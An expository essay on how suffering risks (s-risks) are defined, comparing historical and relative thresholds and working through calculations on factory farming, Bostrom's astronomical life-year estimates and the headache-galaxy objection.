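# Definitions and Taxonomies of Suffering Risks

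## What a suffering risk is

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. By the best-known definition, that means far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The idea comes from research on the very long-term future, in which people or their machines may settle other planets and create new kinds of minds. It is related to the older, more familiar idea of existential risk, which covers human extinction and losses of comparable size. Writers agree on roughly what a suffering risk is but disagree about exactly which risks count.

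Max Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), introduced the idea with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is a digital copy of a human mind. Her owner wants her to run a smart home, and she refuses. Matt, whose job is to make such copies comply, speeds up time for her, so that she lives through many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel notes that the story is not itself an s-risk, and a single victim is indeed far too few. A suffering catastrophe would involve many orders of magnitude more suffering, for instance if a very large population of sentient copies (able to have experiences that feel good or bad) went through the same confinement.

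The definition doesn't depend on that particular picture. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, starts instead with a world about as terrible as anyone can imagine, full of relentless torment and cruelty. He then considers a slightly less terrible world, where somewhat fewer beings suffer or they suffer less severely. The risk of such a world still counts as a suffering risk.

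The definitions in use share the idea of severe suffering on an astronomical scale in the future. Daniel calls it "severe suffering on a cosmic scale". David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), wrote of "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", omitting the word "severe" although they had severe scenarios in mind. The definitions also set different thresholds, since Daniel compares the suffering with all the suffering on Earth to date, while Althaus and Gloor compare it with the suffering we should expect in the future anyway.

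### The chance and the outcome

A risk is a chance that something bad will happen, and it can exist even if that outcome later proves to have been impossible. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because a risk requires only that the outcome has some probability given what people know at the time. The same is true of suffering risks. If computers turn out to be unable to host sentient minds, the multiplied Greta scenario was never possible, but it is still a risk for anyone who cannot rule it out today.

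Writers use "s-risk" for both the risk of an event and the event itself. Tobias Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, begins with "risks of events" and a few answers later defines s-risks as the events themselves. In a 2022 book that Knutsson quotes, Baumann calls them "scenarios". Writers were already using "risk" in both senses before the term "s-risk" existed. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a paper on pandemics in which each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This presumably means a chance of causing extinction, since any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction.

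People probably use "s-risk" for the outcome as well as the risk partly because it is convenient. The field had no equally short noun for the outcome, and even "existential catastrophe" is a relatively rare term, according to Convergence Analysis. Another reason is that no suffering catastrophe has happened. While every example is hypothetical, a list of dangers looks much like a list of possible outcomes, and the loose usage causes few problems. It becomes confusing when people give probabilities, because "a 1% s-risk" might mean a 1% chance of the outcome or a 1% chance that a risk of it arises. Proposals to "reduce" an s-risk are also ambiguous, since they could mean making the outcome less likely or making it less bad.

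In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is a type of event, from an existential risk, which is a risk of such an event. Applying the same distinction to the newer term, a suffering risk is a risk of a particular outcome, a suffering catastrophe.

### Existential risk and Bostrom's grid

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised this to a risk that such life will suffer "premature extinction" or a drastic and irreversible loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm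 potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

With the added word "premature", it is not a catastrophe if humanity dies out at the end of a long and successful run, when the universe can no longer support life. Adding "desirable" introduces a value judgement, and Bostrom accepts that the concept is therefore partly evaluative. All three wordings cover much more than extinction. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists two other ways to lose our potential: a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

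None of the three definitions mentions suffering. They measure a catastrophe by the good that humanity fails to achieve, so an empty universe and a universe full of torment can both count as existential catastrophes, and nothing in the definitions marks the second as worse.

Bostrom did allow for the difference in his diagram of risks. The 2002 version sorts risks into six boxes by scope (how many people are at risk) and intensity (how badly each of them is affected). Each scope, whether personal, local or global, has one box for endurable risks and one for terminal risks. Examples of endurable risks, in order of scope, are a stolen car, a recession in one country and thinning of the ozone layer. A fatal car crash is a personal terminal risk, genocide is a local one, and global terminal risks are existential risks. The 2013 version has finer steps and renames intensity as severity.

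| Axis | Steps, from least to most | Minimum for an existential risk | Label in brackets, beyond the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | personal, local, global, trans-generational, pan-generational | pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations) | (cosmic) |
| Severity | imperceptible, endurable, crushing | crushing (death, or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life) | (hellish) |

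Bostrom explains the bracketed labels in a footnote. A risk has cosmic scope if it would also destroy the potential of our future light cone to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Our future light cone is roughly the region of the universe that anything leaving Earth could ever reach. Severity is hellish if a state is much worse than death or nonexistence. Some theories of value allow for such states, and Bostrom's example is a horrible incurable disease. He sets both extensions aside as conceptual possibilities.

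Daniel used these two dimensions and placed suffering risks at the maximum of both scope and severity. The severity rating fits well if the scale extends beyond death, because being tortured for the rest of one's life with no hope of escape is arguably worse than dying in a car crash. The definition of cosmic scope needs some adjustment. Bostrom calls an outcome cosmic if it leaves our part of the universe unable to produce minds. That excludes the typical suffering catastrophe, which would fill space with minds. Daniel instead means an outcome that threatens all sentient life in the universe.

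Scope, the size of the population at risk, also fits the multiplied Greta case poorly. It suggests a population that already exists or is on its way, but the catastrophe in this case consists largely in creating the victims. Knutsson treats the ability to create vast numbers of new lives as a basic risk factor for s-risks, because there is a limit to how much a fixed population can suffer.

### How large "astronomical" is

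The word "astronomical" in definitions of suffering risks is close to literal. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives three estimates of how much life the future could hold. He used them to show how much good would be lost through extinction, but a future with room for that much life could also contain suffering on the same scale.

The smallest estimate counts only human life on Earth. If the planet remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there would be $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of normal length.

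The next case is biological humans settling other planets. Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years, and arrives at $10^{34}$ life-years in the accessible universe. At $10^{18}$ life-years per planet, this implies around $10^{16}$ settled planets. Bostrom says that several of the inputs are debatable. Even if they were wrong by a few orders of magnitude, the total would still be astronomical.

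The largest estimate assumes that future minds are mostly emulations, working copies of human brains in software, so computing power limits how many can exist. Bostrom assumes that efficient computers around one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second and that a human brain needs $10^{17}$. One star could then run $10^{25}$ emulated brains at once. Over an average stellar lifetime of 5 billion years, that gives $5 \times 10^{34}$ life-years from a single star, more than the biological estimate for the entire accessible universe. For all the reachable stars together, Bostrom's figure is $10^{54}$ life-years, which is meant as a lower bound.

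These numbers are why digital minds come up so often in writing on suffering risks. They also mean that a suffering catastrophe could happen even if only a tiny share of the future went wrong. If one emulated life-year in a billion billion were miserable, there would be $10^{36}$ miserable life-years, a hundred times the estimate for all biological life-years of any quality.

### Where the term came from

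The term goes back to Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019). Tomasik argued that space colonisation would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control of it, and described several ways this could happen: wild animals on newly habitable planets, simulations with sentient inhabitants, and useful algorithms that resemble the pain programs in our brains closely enough to suffer. Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term", and note that Bostrom had once written of a "hyper-existential catastrophe". In 2016 they separated suffering risks from existential risks. They objected that Bostrom's definition groups vast suffering with extinction, and that many people had come to use "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, regardless of how good or bad a surviving future would be.

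Much of this work comes from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. People who hold these views typically think that extra happiness cannot easily make up for severe suffering. Some go further; Knutsson, for example, doubts that positive value exists.

Althaus and Gloor put the disagreement in terms of an exchange rate: how much happiness it takes, according to a person's values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Call the rate $N$, and let $H$ and $S$ be the happiness and suffering that the future will contain in expectation. The future is then good on balance, by that person's values, only if

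$$\frac{H}{S} > N.$$

Say the future holds a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 will think it well worth having, and someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 will think it worse than nothing, without the two disagreeing about a single fact. (There is a catch with the units. Nobody can state the ratio $H/S$ without first deciding how much happiness is the same size as how much suffering. Althaus and Gloor treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as roughly equal for this purpose.)

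The exchange rate affects how much suffering risks matter relative to other things, but people who disagree about it can still agree that these risks matter. Baumann points out that nearly every plausible value system regards involuntary suffering as bad, other things equal, so a classical utilitarian who thinks a flourishing future could outweigh a great deal of suffering still has a reason to want less suffering in it.

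### What a definition has to settle

The common core does not settle how much suffering is enough, what to compare it with, or whose suffering counts. "Astronomical" does not specify an amount, and a quantity far larger than all the suffering in Earth's past could still be negligible in a future with $10^{54}$ life-years. Ord's wording mentions only humanity, but Convergence Analysis quotes an explanation from the same book that this is not meant to exclude other animals or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. Whose suffering counts matters greatly for suffering risks because most of the potential victims are not human in the ordinary sense.

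In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni sorts suffering risks by cause into incidental ones (a side effect of pursuing some other goal), agential ones (intentional harm) and natural ones (no agent involved). A definition that required someone to be responsible would exclude natural risks, however much suffering they involved.

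## Factory farming: how much suffering is enough?

Factory farming is the strongest candidate among human activities for a suffering catastrophe that is already happening. People kill tens of billions of animals for food each year, most of them after lives that many people consider worse than no life at all. DiGiovanni thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Even so, it seems to fall short of the historical threshold, which requires suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. How far short it falls depends on how one reads the definition.

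### The definition, word by word

The threshold dates from 2017, when Daniel required the suffering to be severe, cosmic in scale and far greater than "all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) kept the requirement but replaced "cosmic" with "astronomical", as did Baumann in the 2022 book that Knutsson quotes.

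"Severe" describes how bad things are for each victim, not how many victims there are. Daniel uses it in this sense when he calls s-risks "roughly as severe as factory farming, but with an even larger scope". His example is chickens in battery cages, whose lives he considers so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence. That threshold is well short of torture. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients had not necessarily experienced these conditions, so Sotala and Gloor also point to people who have such conditions and choose euthanasia.

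Some definitions omit the word. Baumann's FAQ requires only "suffering on an astronomical scale", and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours refers to "vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far". The spoken version of Daniel's talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, instead adds a condition by referring to "severe involuntary suffering". Factory farming easily meets that condition, since chickens don't choose to be farmed.

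"Cosmic" makes more sense as a description of how much suffering there is than of where it happens. The word does suggest a location, and Daniel pictured victims across the whole universe, but on Bostrom's figures a single star could power $10^{25}$ emulated brains, and it would be odd to exclude their torment because it took place in one solar system. However, the only quantity in the definition is in the clause after "cosmic", so "cosmic" and "astronomical" themselves add little to the definition.

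Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, gives the most definite answer to how much "vastly" means. Baumann says in a footnote that animal agriculture is not a realised s-risk because the suffering would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. That means at least a hundredfold, and more naturally a thousandfold or more. An earlier introduction by Baumann (2017) is less strict, describing s-risks as "far larger" than factory farming or wild animal suffering, but not necessarily by many orders of magnitude. The two statements are compatible if "several" means two or three and "many" means ten, but they leave a wide range. Sotala and Gloor at one point require only "many times more suffering" than in Earth's history, which could mean twenty times.

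The last element is the baseline, and here the wordings differ more than they seem to.

- Daniel's baseline is everything on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor spell out that this includes suffering from natural causes as well as atrocities and abuses.
- Baumann's 2018 footnote has "current suffering".
- Baumann's 2017 introduction has "anything we've done so far", which leaves out whatever humans didn't cause.
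- Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* has "anything that has occurred so far in history (that we know of)". Rozas, in *Review of the book*, similarly paraphrases Baumann's 2022 definition as suffering "on an unprecedented scale".

The last two items could be much easier to satisfy than Daniel's version. To exceed *anything* that has occurred, an outcome only has to involve more suffering than the worst single episode in history, whereas Daniel's version requires more than all episodes combined. If factory farming is the worst episode so far, it is the benchmark for the last two items on this reading.

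"Current suffering" is a rate, measured per year, while "all suffering so far" is a total that builds up over time. A practice that never grows can eventually cause more suffering than any fixed total, but its yearly suffering never rises above its current rate. If factory farming continued at today's level for a hundred thousand years, it might pass Daniel's test but would still fail Baumann's.

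The words "so far" also create a small logical problem. Suffering from factory farming is part of the suffering that has existed so far, and a part can't be larger than the whole. Taken literally, the definition rules out any suffering catastrophe that has already finished, no matter how large. The sensible fix is to compare an event's suffering with all the suffering before it. For factory farming, the question is then whether the suffering on farms in recent decades vastly exceeds all earlier suffering.

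### Counting people and farm animals

Nobody can measure all the suffering in Earth's history, but it is possible to do the sum for people and farmed land animals. (Including wild animals, and insects above all, would raise the baseline enormously.)

DiGiovanni gives about 10 billion land animals killed for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. If the number rose in a straight line, the average was 40 billion a year, and over fifty years that makes

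$$\frac{10 + 70}{2}\ \text{billion} \times 50 = 2\ \text{trillion animals}.$$

If it grew by a constant percentage each year instead, the total would be about 1.5 trillion. The number has kept rising. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports 83 billion for 2022, the great majority of them chickens. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) reports 87.9 billion for 2024. Adding 2021 to 2024 at around 85 billion a year would bring the total to 2.3 trillion. For simplicity, the rest of the calculation stops at 2020.

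The usual estimate of how many people have ever lived comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), whose *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number at about 117 billion births up to 2022. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* uses another method and estimates slightly more than 93 billion. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates 66 billion, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion. It argues that PRB's assumed life expectancy of 10 to 12 years for most of history is lower than scholars have documented for any stable population.

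The animals killed in those fifty years outnumber all the people ever born by about 17 to 1 using PRB's figure, and about 30 to 1 using the figure from Random Lives. These ratios are large, but far short of several orders of magnitude.

Years of life are a better measure of suffering than a head count, though, because a broiler chicken lives for weeks and a person may live for decades. For people, dividing the births in each period of PRB's table by that period's birth rate gives the years lived, which total about 2 trillion. The populations in Random Lives give slightly less than 2 trillion. The two sources differ by nearly a factor of two on births but are close on years of life, because they mostly disagree about how quickly people died and were replaced, and much less about how many were alive at any time.

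The food news site Green Queen reports an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, about 23 billion at any one time, which implies that roughly 31 billion farmed land animals are alive at once. Green Queen's slaughter figures add up to about 81 billion animals a year, so the average animal lives for about four and a half months. Two trillion such lives total around 0.8 trillion years.

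That reverses the result of the head count. Farmed animals since 1970 have lived less than half as many years as people have in all of history. (More than four-fifths of the human years fall before 1950, so it makes little difference whether one compares with all human history or only the part before factory farming.)

What remains is intensity. Let $w$ be the average suffering in a year of a farmed animal's life, divided by the average suffering in a year of human life. Then

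$$\frac{\text{suffering on farms, 1970–2020}}{\text{all human suffering}} \approx \frac{0.8\,w}{2} = 0.4\,w.$$

If a year in a cage is more than 2.5 times as bad as an average human year, farmed animals have already suffered more in fifty years than humanity has in its whole existence. Many people would accept that, but many others would say that a chicken's experience is too faint. If "vastly" means a thousandfold, $w$ would have to be 2,500 to pass the threshold, which is hard to believe even for someone who takes animals very seriously. Suppose that people on average spend 1% of their lives in severe suffering and that farmed animals spend all of theirs in suffering of the same severity. Ignoring milder suffering, $w$ is then 100, and factory farming is 40 times worse than all human history. That might just be enough on the loosest reading of "vastly", though no one defending the threshold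 seems to have had this result in mind.

A baseline that includes both people and farmed animals gives a sense of how large a qualifying outcome would have to be. If we assume, only to get a number, that every year of life contains the same amount of suffering, this baseline is 2.8 trillion life-years.

| "Vastly" read as | Life-years needed | Multiple of all farming, 1970–2020 | Time at today's farm population |
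|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 35 | 900 years |
| 100 times | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 350 | 9,000 years |
| 1,000 times | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 3,500 | 90,000 years |

The assumptions behind the table pull in different directions:

- The baseline leaves out fish, farm animals before 1970, and animals missing from the slaughter statistics, such as male chicks killed in the egg industry. A full count would raise the bar.
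- It treats all farmed animals as factory-farmed, though the share is 74% now and was presumably lower in 1970. That flatters factory farming's chances of qualifying.
- It assumes that the average animal's lifespan has stayed the same since 1970. Lifespans have probably fallen as chickens took over, in which case the animals' total is somewhat too low.
- It gives a chicken's year the same weight as a person's. This matters less than one might think, because a higher weight for animals raises the baseline along with the suffering on farms. However large the weight, a thousandfold excess would still take about 25,000 years at today's farm population.

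Sotala and Gloor, as well as Knutsson, raise the possibility that future minds could suffer more intensely than any existing animal can. If such minds suffered ten times as intensely as the baseline average, a tenth as many life-years would amount to the same total suffering.

The answer is different if the baseline is Baumann's "current suffering". About 8 billion people and 31 billion farmed land animals are alive now, which amounts to 39 billion life-years per year. At that rate, the historical baseline of 2.8 trillion life-years would accumulate in about 72 years. An outcome a thousand times worse than the present would therefore meet Baumann's test from its first day, but it would have to last about 72 years to exceed the historical total a thousandfold. The gap between the baselines would be much wider if wild animals counted, since they suffered for hundreds of millions of years before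 farming began.

### Many mild pains

In a future with enough people, mild toothache alone would meet a purely quantitative test. If each of the $10^{34}$ years of biological human life in Bostrom's estimate contained one hour of mild toothache and nothing else unpleasant, the total would be around $10^{30}$ years of toothache. Even if a year of toothache counted for only a trillionth of the suffering in an ordinary year of life in the past, the total suffering would still be hundreds of thousands of times the baseline.

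Hardly anyone would call this a suffering catastrophe, and the word "severe" is there to exclude it. It is not obvious how the versions without "severe" could do so. Sotala and Gloor describe a widespread view that no number of minor pains can add up to something worse than an instant of torture. Someone who holds this view would leave mild pains out of the sum.

But then there has to be a cut-off, and it is hard to place. Replacing one person's agony with very slightly milder pain for a thousand people seems worse overall. Repeating that step often enough leads to a vast number of people with toothache, which is apparently worse than the original agony. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step did not make things worse. A definition that includes the word "severe" has the same difficulty, since suffering just below the cut-off would count for nothing even if $10^{30}$ beings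 endured it. The scenarios that people worry about are far above any plausible cut-off, so this mostly affects contrived cases.

The definition also, oddly, compares *severe* suffering in the future with *all* suffering in the past, however mild. If only severe suffering counted on both sides, the baseline would be smaller, and so the threshold would be lower. None of the definitions makes clear which comparison is intended, and the choice could matter for factory farming. The 1% in the calculation above assumes that only severe suffering counts on both sides.

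### Centuries of the same thing

The table implies that factory farming could become a suffering catastrophe just by continuing for long enough. That is true only if thousands of years of steady suffering count as one event.

Knutsson's view of disasters allows for this, since they may be chronic, lack a sudden beginning, and be spread out in space. A plausible example is the perpetual totalitarian dictatorship that 80,000 Hours mentions as a possible outcome worse than extinction. If it ruled 10 billion people for a million years, the total would be $10^{16}$ life-years, about 3,500 times the baseline in the table. It would be strange to exclude this case because no single century was much worse than the twentieth. If we compared yearly rates, however, the dictatorship would not come close to qualifying on population alone.

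Sotala and Gloor classify outcomes more narrowly. They define an "astronomical suffering outcome" as one where, at some point in time, a fraction of the population suffers enough to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history. Comparing a point in time with all of history is somewhat awkward, because the amount of suffering at a moment depends on how long the moment lasts. The million-year dictatorship belongs in a category for astronomical suffering summed over all generations, which Sotala and Gloor mention in a footnote but left out because they decided three categories were enough.

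If suffering can accumulate slowly, almost any long future could count as a suffering catastrophe, even one with no space travel, digital minds or new forms of cruelty. If the number of people and farmed animals and their average suffering stayed the same, future suffering would exceed ten times the historical total in about 720 years and a thousand times in about 72,000. Bostrom's smallest estimate allows for a billion years of human life on Earth.

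One solution is to require a common cause, so that one regime or one industry counts as a single event but the whole of future history doesn't. This fits the word "events" in Baumann's FAQ, but it fits less well with "scenarios" in Baumann's 2022 definition, because a scenario can cover an entire future. Anyone applying the rule would also have to decide how finely to divide causes, since factory farming could count as one cause or as a thousand companies in a hundred countries.

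### Happiness elsewhere

The historical threshold is defined only in terms of suffering. On a plain reading, happiness doesn't offset any of that suffering, either in the future or in the past baseline. An outcome with a trillion miserable lives therefore counts the same whether it also contains a thousand trillion happy lives or none.

Knutsson asks whether a mixed outcome, with many horrible lives and also more fortunate ones, counts as a risk or disaster, given the positive value it supposedly contains. Knutsson answers yes and adds that people generally understand s-risks to include mixed outcomes as long as these contain vast severe suffering. The yes is unsurprising, since Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, but the claim about how people use the term doesn't depend on that doubt.

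Sotala and Gloor reach the same result by separating the amount of suffering from the balance between unhappy and happy lives. Besides astronomical suffering outcomes, they define a "net suffering outcome", in which predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones at some point in time. A "pan-generational net suffering outcome" is one in which the same holds across all the people who will ever live. If a small fraction of an enormous population suffered terribly while everyone else did well, that could be an astronomical suffering outcome without being a net one. If most people alive today were miserable, that would be a net suffering outcome but not an astronomical one, because the suffering would fall far below the historical threshold.

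This also explains how people with very different values can share the definition. Sotala and Gloor think a classical utilitarian might accept an astronomical suffering outcome, or even a temporary net suffering outcome, in exchange for more happiness, but would always want to avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome. Such a person can agree that an astronomical suffering outcome is a suffering catastrophe and still think the future containing it is worth having.

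Not everyone uses the term this way, however. According to 80,000 Hours, people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction. This definition depends on how one weighs happiness against suffering, so two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it was a suffering catastrophe. Daniel's threshold avoids this, which seems a good reason to leave happiness out of the definition.

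### Is the line arbitrary?

A fixed threshold is attractive mainly because it requires no forecast. Its baseline is past suffering, so an optimist and a pessimist about the future can agree on whether a described outcome counts. It is also easy to explain, since "much more suffering than there has ever been" gives a newcomer roughly the right idea.

The baseline is hard to estimate, but the standard scenarios exceed it by so much that even a millionfold error would not change whether they qualify as suffering risks. If only one emulated life-year in a billion billion were miserable, the total would still be more than $10^{23}$ times the baseline for people and farmed animals. The uncertainty matters for cases near the threshold, such as factory farming on a few hundred planets.

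A more serious complaint is that the threshold doesn't mark an important difference between outcomes. Extinction is a natural boundary because a species can recover from a disaster only if it survives, but suffering has no similar boundary. An outcome with 90% of the required suffering is nearly as bad as one that just qualifies, and deserves nearly as much effort to prevent. The threshold also depends on how much suffering has already occurred, which has nothing to do with the outcome itself. A smaller catastrophe would qualify if there had been less suffering in the past. If "so far" means up to today, the baseline for people and farmed animals is growing by about 1.4% a year, so each year of factory farming makes it slightly harder for a future disaster to qualify.

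The complaint is correct, but it is only a reason not to use the threshold to set priorities. An arbitrary threshold does little harm as a label for a field of research, provided nobody concludes that suffering below it is unimportant. Baumann does not, and treats factory farming as a moral catastrophe and as a model for suffering that arises as a side effect.

People who study extinction can call a lesser disaster a "global catastrophic risk", but there is no settled term for a risk of enormous but less than astronomical suffering. "Catastrophic suffering risk" would be a natural choice, but it sounds worse than "suffering risk" even though it is supposed to mean something smaller. "Net suffering outcome" describes the balance of happy and unhappy lives, and "moral catastrophe" doesn't indicate a size. Someone who wanted to warn about a tenfold expansion of factory farming would have to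 describe it at length, or call it an s-risk and invite an argument about the definition.

The threshold may also include too much. 80,000 Hours points out that the future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth's past just because it could contain so many more individuals. A fairly happy civilisation may therefore meet a threshold that factory farming does not. Daniel's own page now opens with a later definition that compares suffering with the amount we should expect in the future anyway.

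## A happy galaxy with headaches: enough compared with what?

The Center on Long-Term Risk dropped the historical threshold partly because of a hypothetical future that Lukas Gloor described in a 2022 comment on MichaelA's post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020). In it, a civilisation has turned the whole galaxy into a utopia, except that people still get occasional headaches. With enough people, the headaches could add up to far more suffering than Earth has ever seen, so the older definition would count them as a suffering catastrophe.

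The calculation is the same as for mild toothache. If the galaxy has a hundred million settled planets, each with $10^{18}$ years of human life, and everyone has a headache for ten hours a year, the total time spent with a headache is about 40 billion times the total time lived by all the people and farmed land animals in the historical baseline.

The word "severe" in Daniel's wording would exclude most headaches, but MichaelA's post quotes the definition without it, and Gloor was replying to that version. A similar case, raised four years earlier, counts against both wordings. In November 2018, Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* announced a fund to reduce "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from artificial intelligence. A commenter objected to equating s-risks with worst-case risks, and quoted an explanation of s-risks that gave the example of a future with $10^{35}$ happy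 individuals and $10^{25}$ unhappy ones. That is one unhappy individual in ten billion, so a planet with today's human population would probably have one or none. The commenter called this "a pretty amazing outcome" and asked whether the fund would regard human extinction as benign by comparison.

One of the fund's managers answered that it would not. The manager personally held a view of that kind but said it wouldn't affect grants, because the fund wanted to avoid anything weakly positive on some plausible moral views and very negative on others. The manager added that the team was already thinking about a new definition, which might cover only the few percent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering.

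### The revised definition

The Center on Long-Term Risk eventually adopted a slightly different definition, in which s-risks are "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts" and "significant" means "significant relative to expected future suffering". Expected future suffering is a probability-weighted average that covers only "action-relevant" suffering, meaning suffering that our civilisation could influence.

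This wording was added to Althaus and Gloor's essay some time after it first came out in 2016, though later writers tend to credit the definition to that year. A catalogue's copy of the abstract, filed under 2019, still has "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the current abstract has "cosmically significant amounts". In December 2019 the organisation now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) repeated the older definition, noting that it might change soon. A comment under the fund's launch post announced the new definition on behalf of "CLR", a name the organisation took in March 2020, so the change probably dates from that month or later. By September 2022 Gloor was calling the older definition outdated.

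Gloor gave two reasons for the change. First, calling the headache galaxy an s-risk seems to imply that somebody ought to prevent the galaxy. Nobody at the center meant this, but over the years they received a lot of feedback that it was off-putting. Second, even people who care about the long-term future and give suffering special weight might not make headaches a priority. If the term covers headaches anyway, listeners may conclude that s-risks in general are unimportant.

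I think most readers would agree that the second reason is better, because there is another way to deal with the first. The definition is about events, and the event in this case is the headaches, not the civilisation whose people have them. Another commenter on the launch post argued similarly that the part of the future containing the $10^{25}$ unhappy individuals sounds like an s-risk even if the universe as a whole is good. The fund manager agreed that it matters *how* someone prevents the suffering. A cure that leaves everyone's happiness intact would be desirable under almost every value system, but very few would favour a "solution" that also got rid of the happy people.

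### The threshold as a formula

Let $S$ be the suffering in a possible future and $p_i$ the probability of each future $i$. The relative threshold then says that an outcome qualifies if

$$S \ge k \cdot E[S], \qquad E[S] = \sum_i p_i S_i.$$

The constant $k$ stands for "significant", and the definition doesn't specify it.

Suppose there are only three possible futures, containing 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 units of suffering, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Then

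$$E[S] = 0.9 + 90 + 10{,}000 \approx 10{,}091.$$

The middle future contains about a tenth of that. Now suppose someone makes the worst future a thousand times less likely, so that its probability falls to 0.001% and the mildest future becomes more likely by the same amount. Expected suffering falls to about 101, and the middle future, which hasn't changed, now contains about ten times the expected amount.

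| Suffering in the future | Multiple of $E[S]$, worst future at 1% | Share of $E[S]$, worst future at 1% | Multiple of $E[S]$, worst future at 0.001% | Share of $E[S]$, worst future at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 9.9 | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 99% | 9,910 | 10% |

("Share" is a future's probability times its suffering, as a percentage of the total.)

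For any $k$ between about 0.1 and 9.9, the middle future becomes a suffering catastrophe only because a different catastrophe has become less likely. Relative poverty lines work similarly. When typical incomes fall, some people no longer count as poor even though they have no more money than before.

If $k$ is 1 or less, at least one possible future always qualifies as an s-risk, because the future with the most suffering can't have less than the average. Nobody could ever eliminate s-risks, since removing the worst future would always leave another that qualifies. If the only uncertainty were whether people would have ten or twenty hours of headache a year, the twenty-hour future would qualify.

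A $k$ well above 1 has the opposite problem. A future with probability $p$ contributes at least $pS$ to the average, so $S$ can't exceed $E[S]/p$. With $k = 10$, nothing with a probability above 10% could be an s-risk, however horrible it was, which would be an odd thing to settle by definition. In ordinary speech, a tenth or even a hundredth of a total can be significant, so a $k$ below 1 seems closest to what the wording means.

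But with a low $k$, the relative test can't exclude the headache galaxy on its own. If the headache galaxy is the mildest future in the table and $k$ is 0.01, it falls just short of the threshold in the 0.001% forecast (the exact multiple is 0.0099). It would meet the threshold under a slightly more hopeful forecast.

Gloor's later version, from 2023, requires the suffering to be both astronomical in scope, for instance more than Earth has seen so far, and significant compared with other sources of expected future suffering. The first threshold excludes trivial cases in small futures, such as the choice between ten and twenty hours of headache on a single planet that lasts only a few centuries. It doesn't exclude the headache galaxy, which easily exceeds Earth's past suffering, unless the suffering must also be severe. The second threshold excludes that galaxy, given the belief that much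 worse futures are reasonably likely.

The same applies to the $10^{25}$ unhappy individuals. Althaus and Gloor's essay still presents them as an s-risk alongside the revised definition, but it isn't clear that they meet it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a future in which $10^{35}$ individuals are equally unhappy. That chance alone adds the equivalent of $10^{29}$ unhappy individuals to expected suffering, ten thousand times as many as in the example. The example would reach a hundredth of $E[S]$ only if the probability of the much worse future were below about one in a hundred million.

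### A disaster that is almost certain

The formula compares whole futures, while the definition is about events. A critic on the Effective Altruism Foundation thread pointed out that this allows several readings, and tested them on an event that is 99.9999999% likely and would cause a tremendous amount of suffering, which intuitively is a clear case of an s-risk.

To see how the readings differ, let $D$ be the extra suffering if the event happens, $p$ the probability of the event, and $R$ the suffering we expect from everything else. Expected future suffering is then $R + pD$. Suppose $D$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 1,000.

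| What has to be significant | Compared with | Ratio in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The rise in expected suffering on learning that the event will happen, $(1-p)D$ | $R + pD$ | about a billionth |
| The difference the event makes, $D$ | $R + pD$ | about 1 |
| The difference the event makes, $D$ | $R$ | 1,000 |

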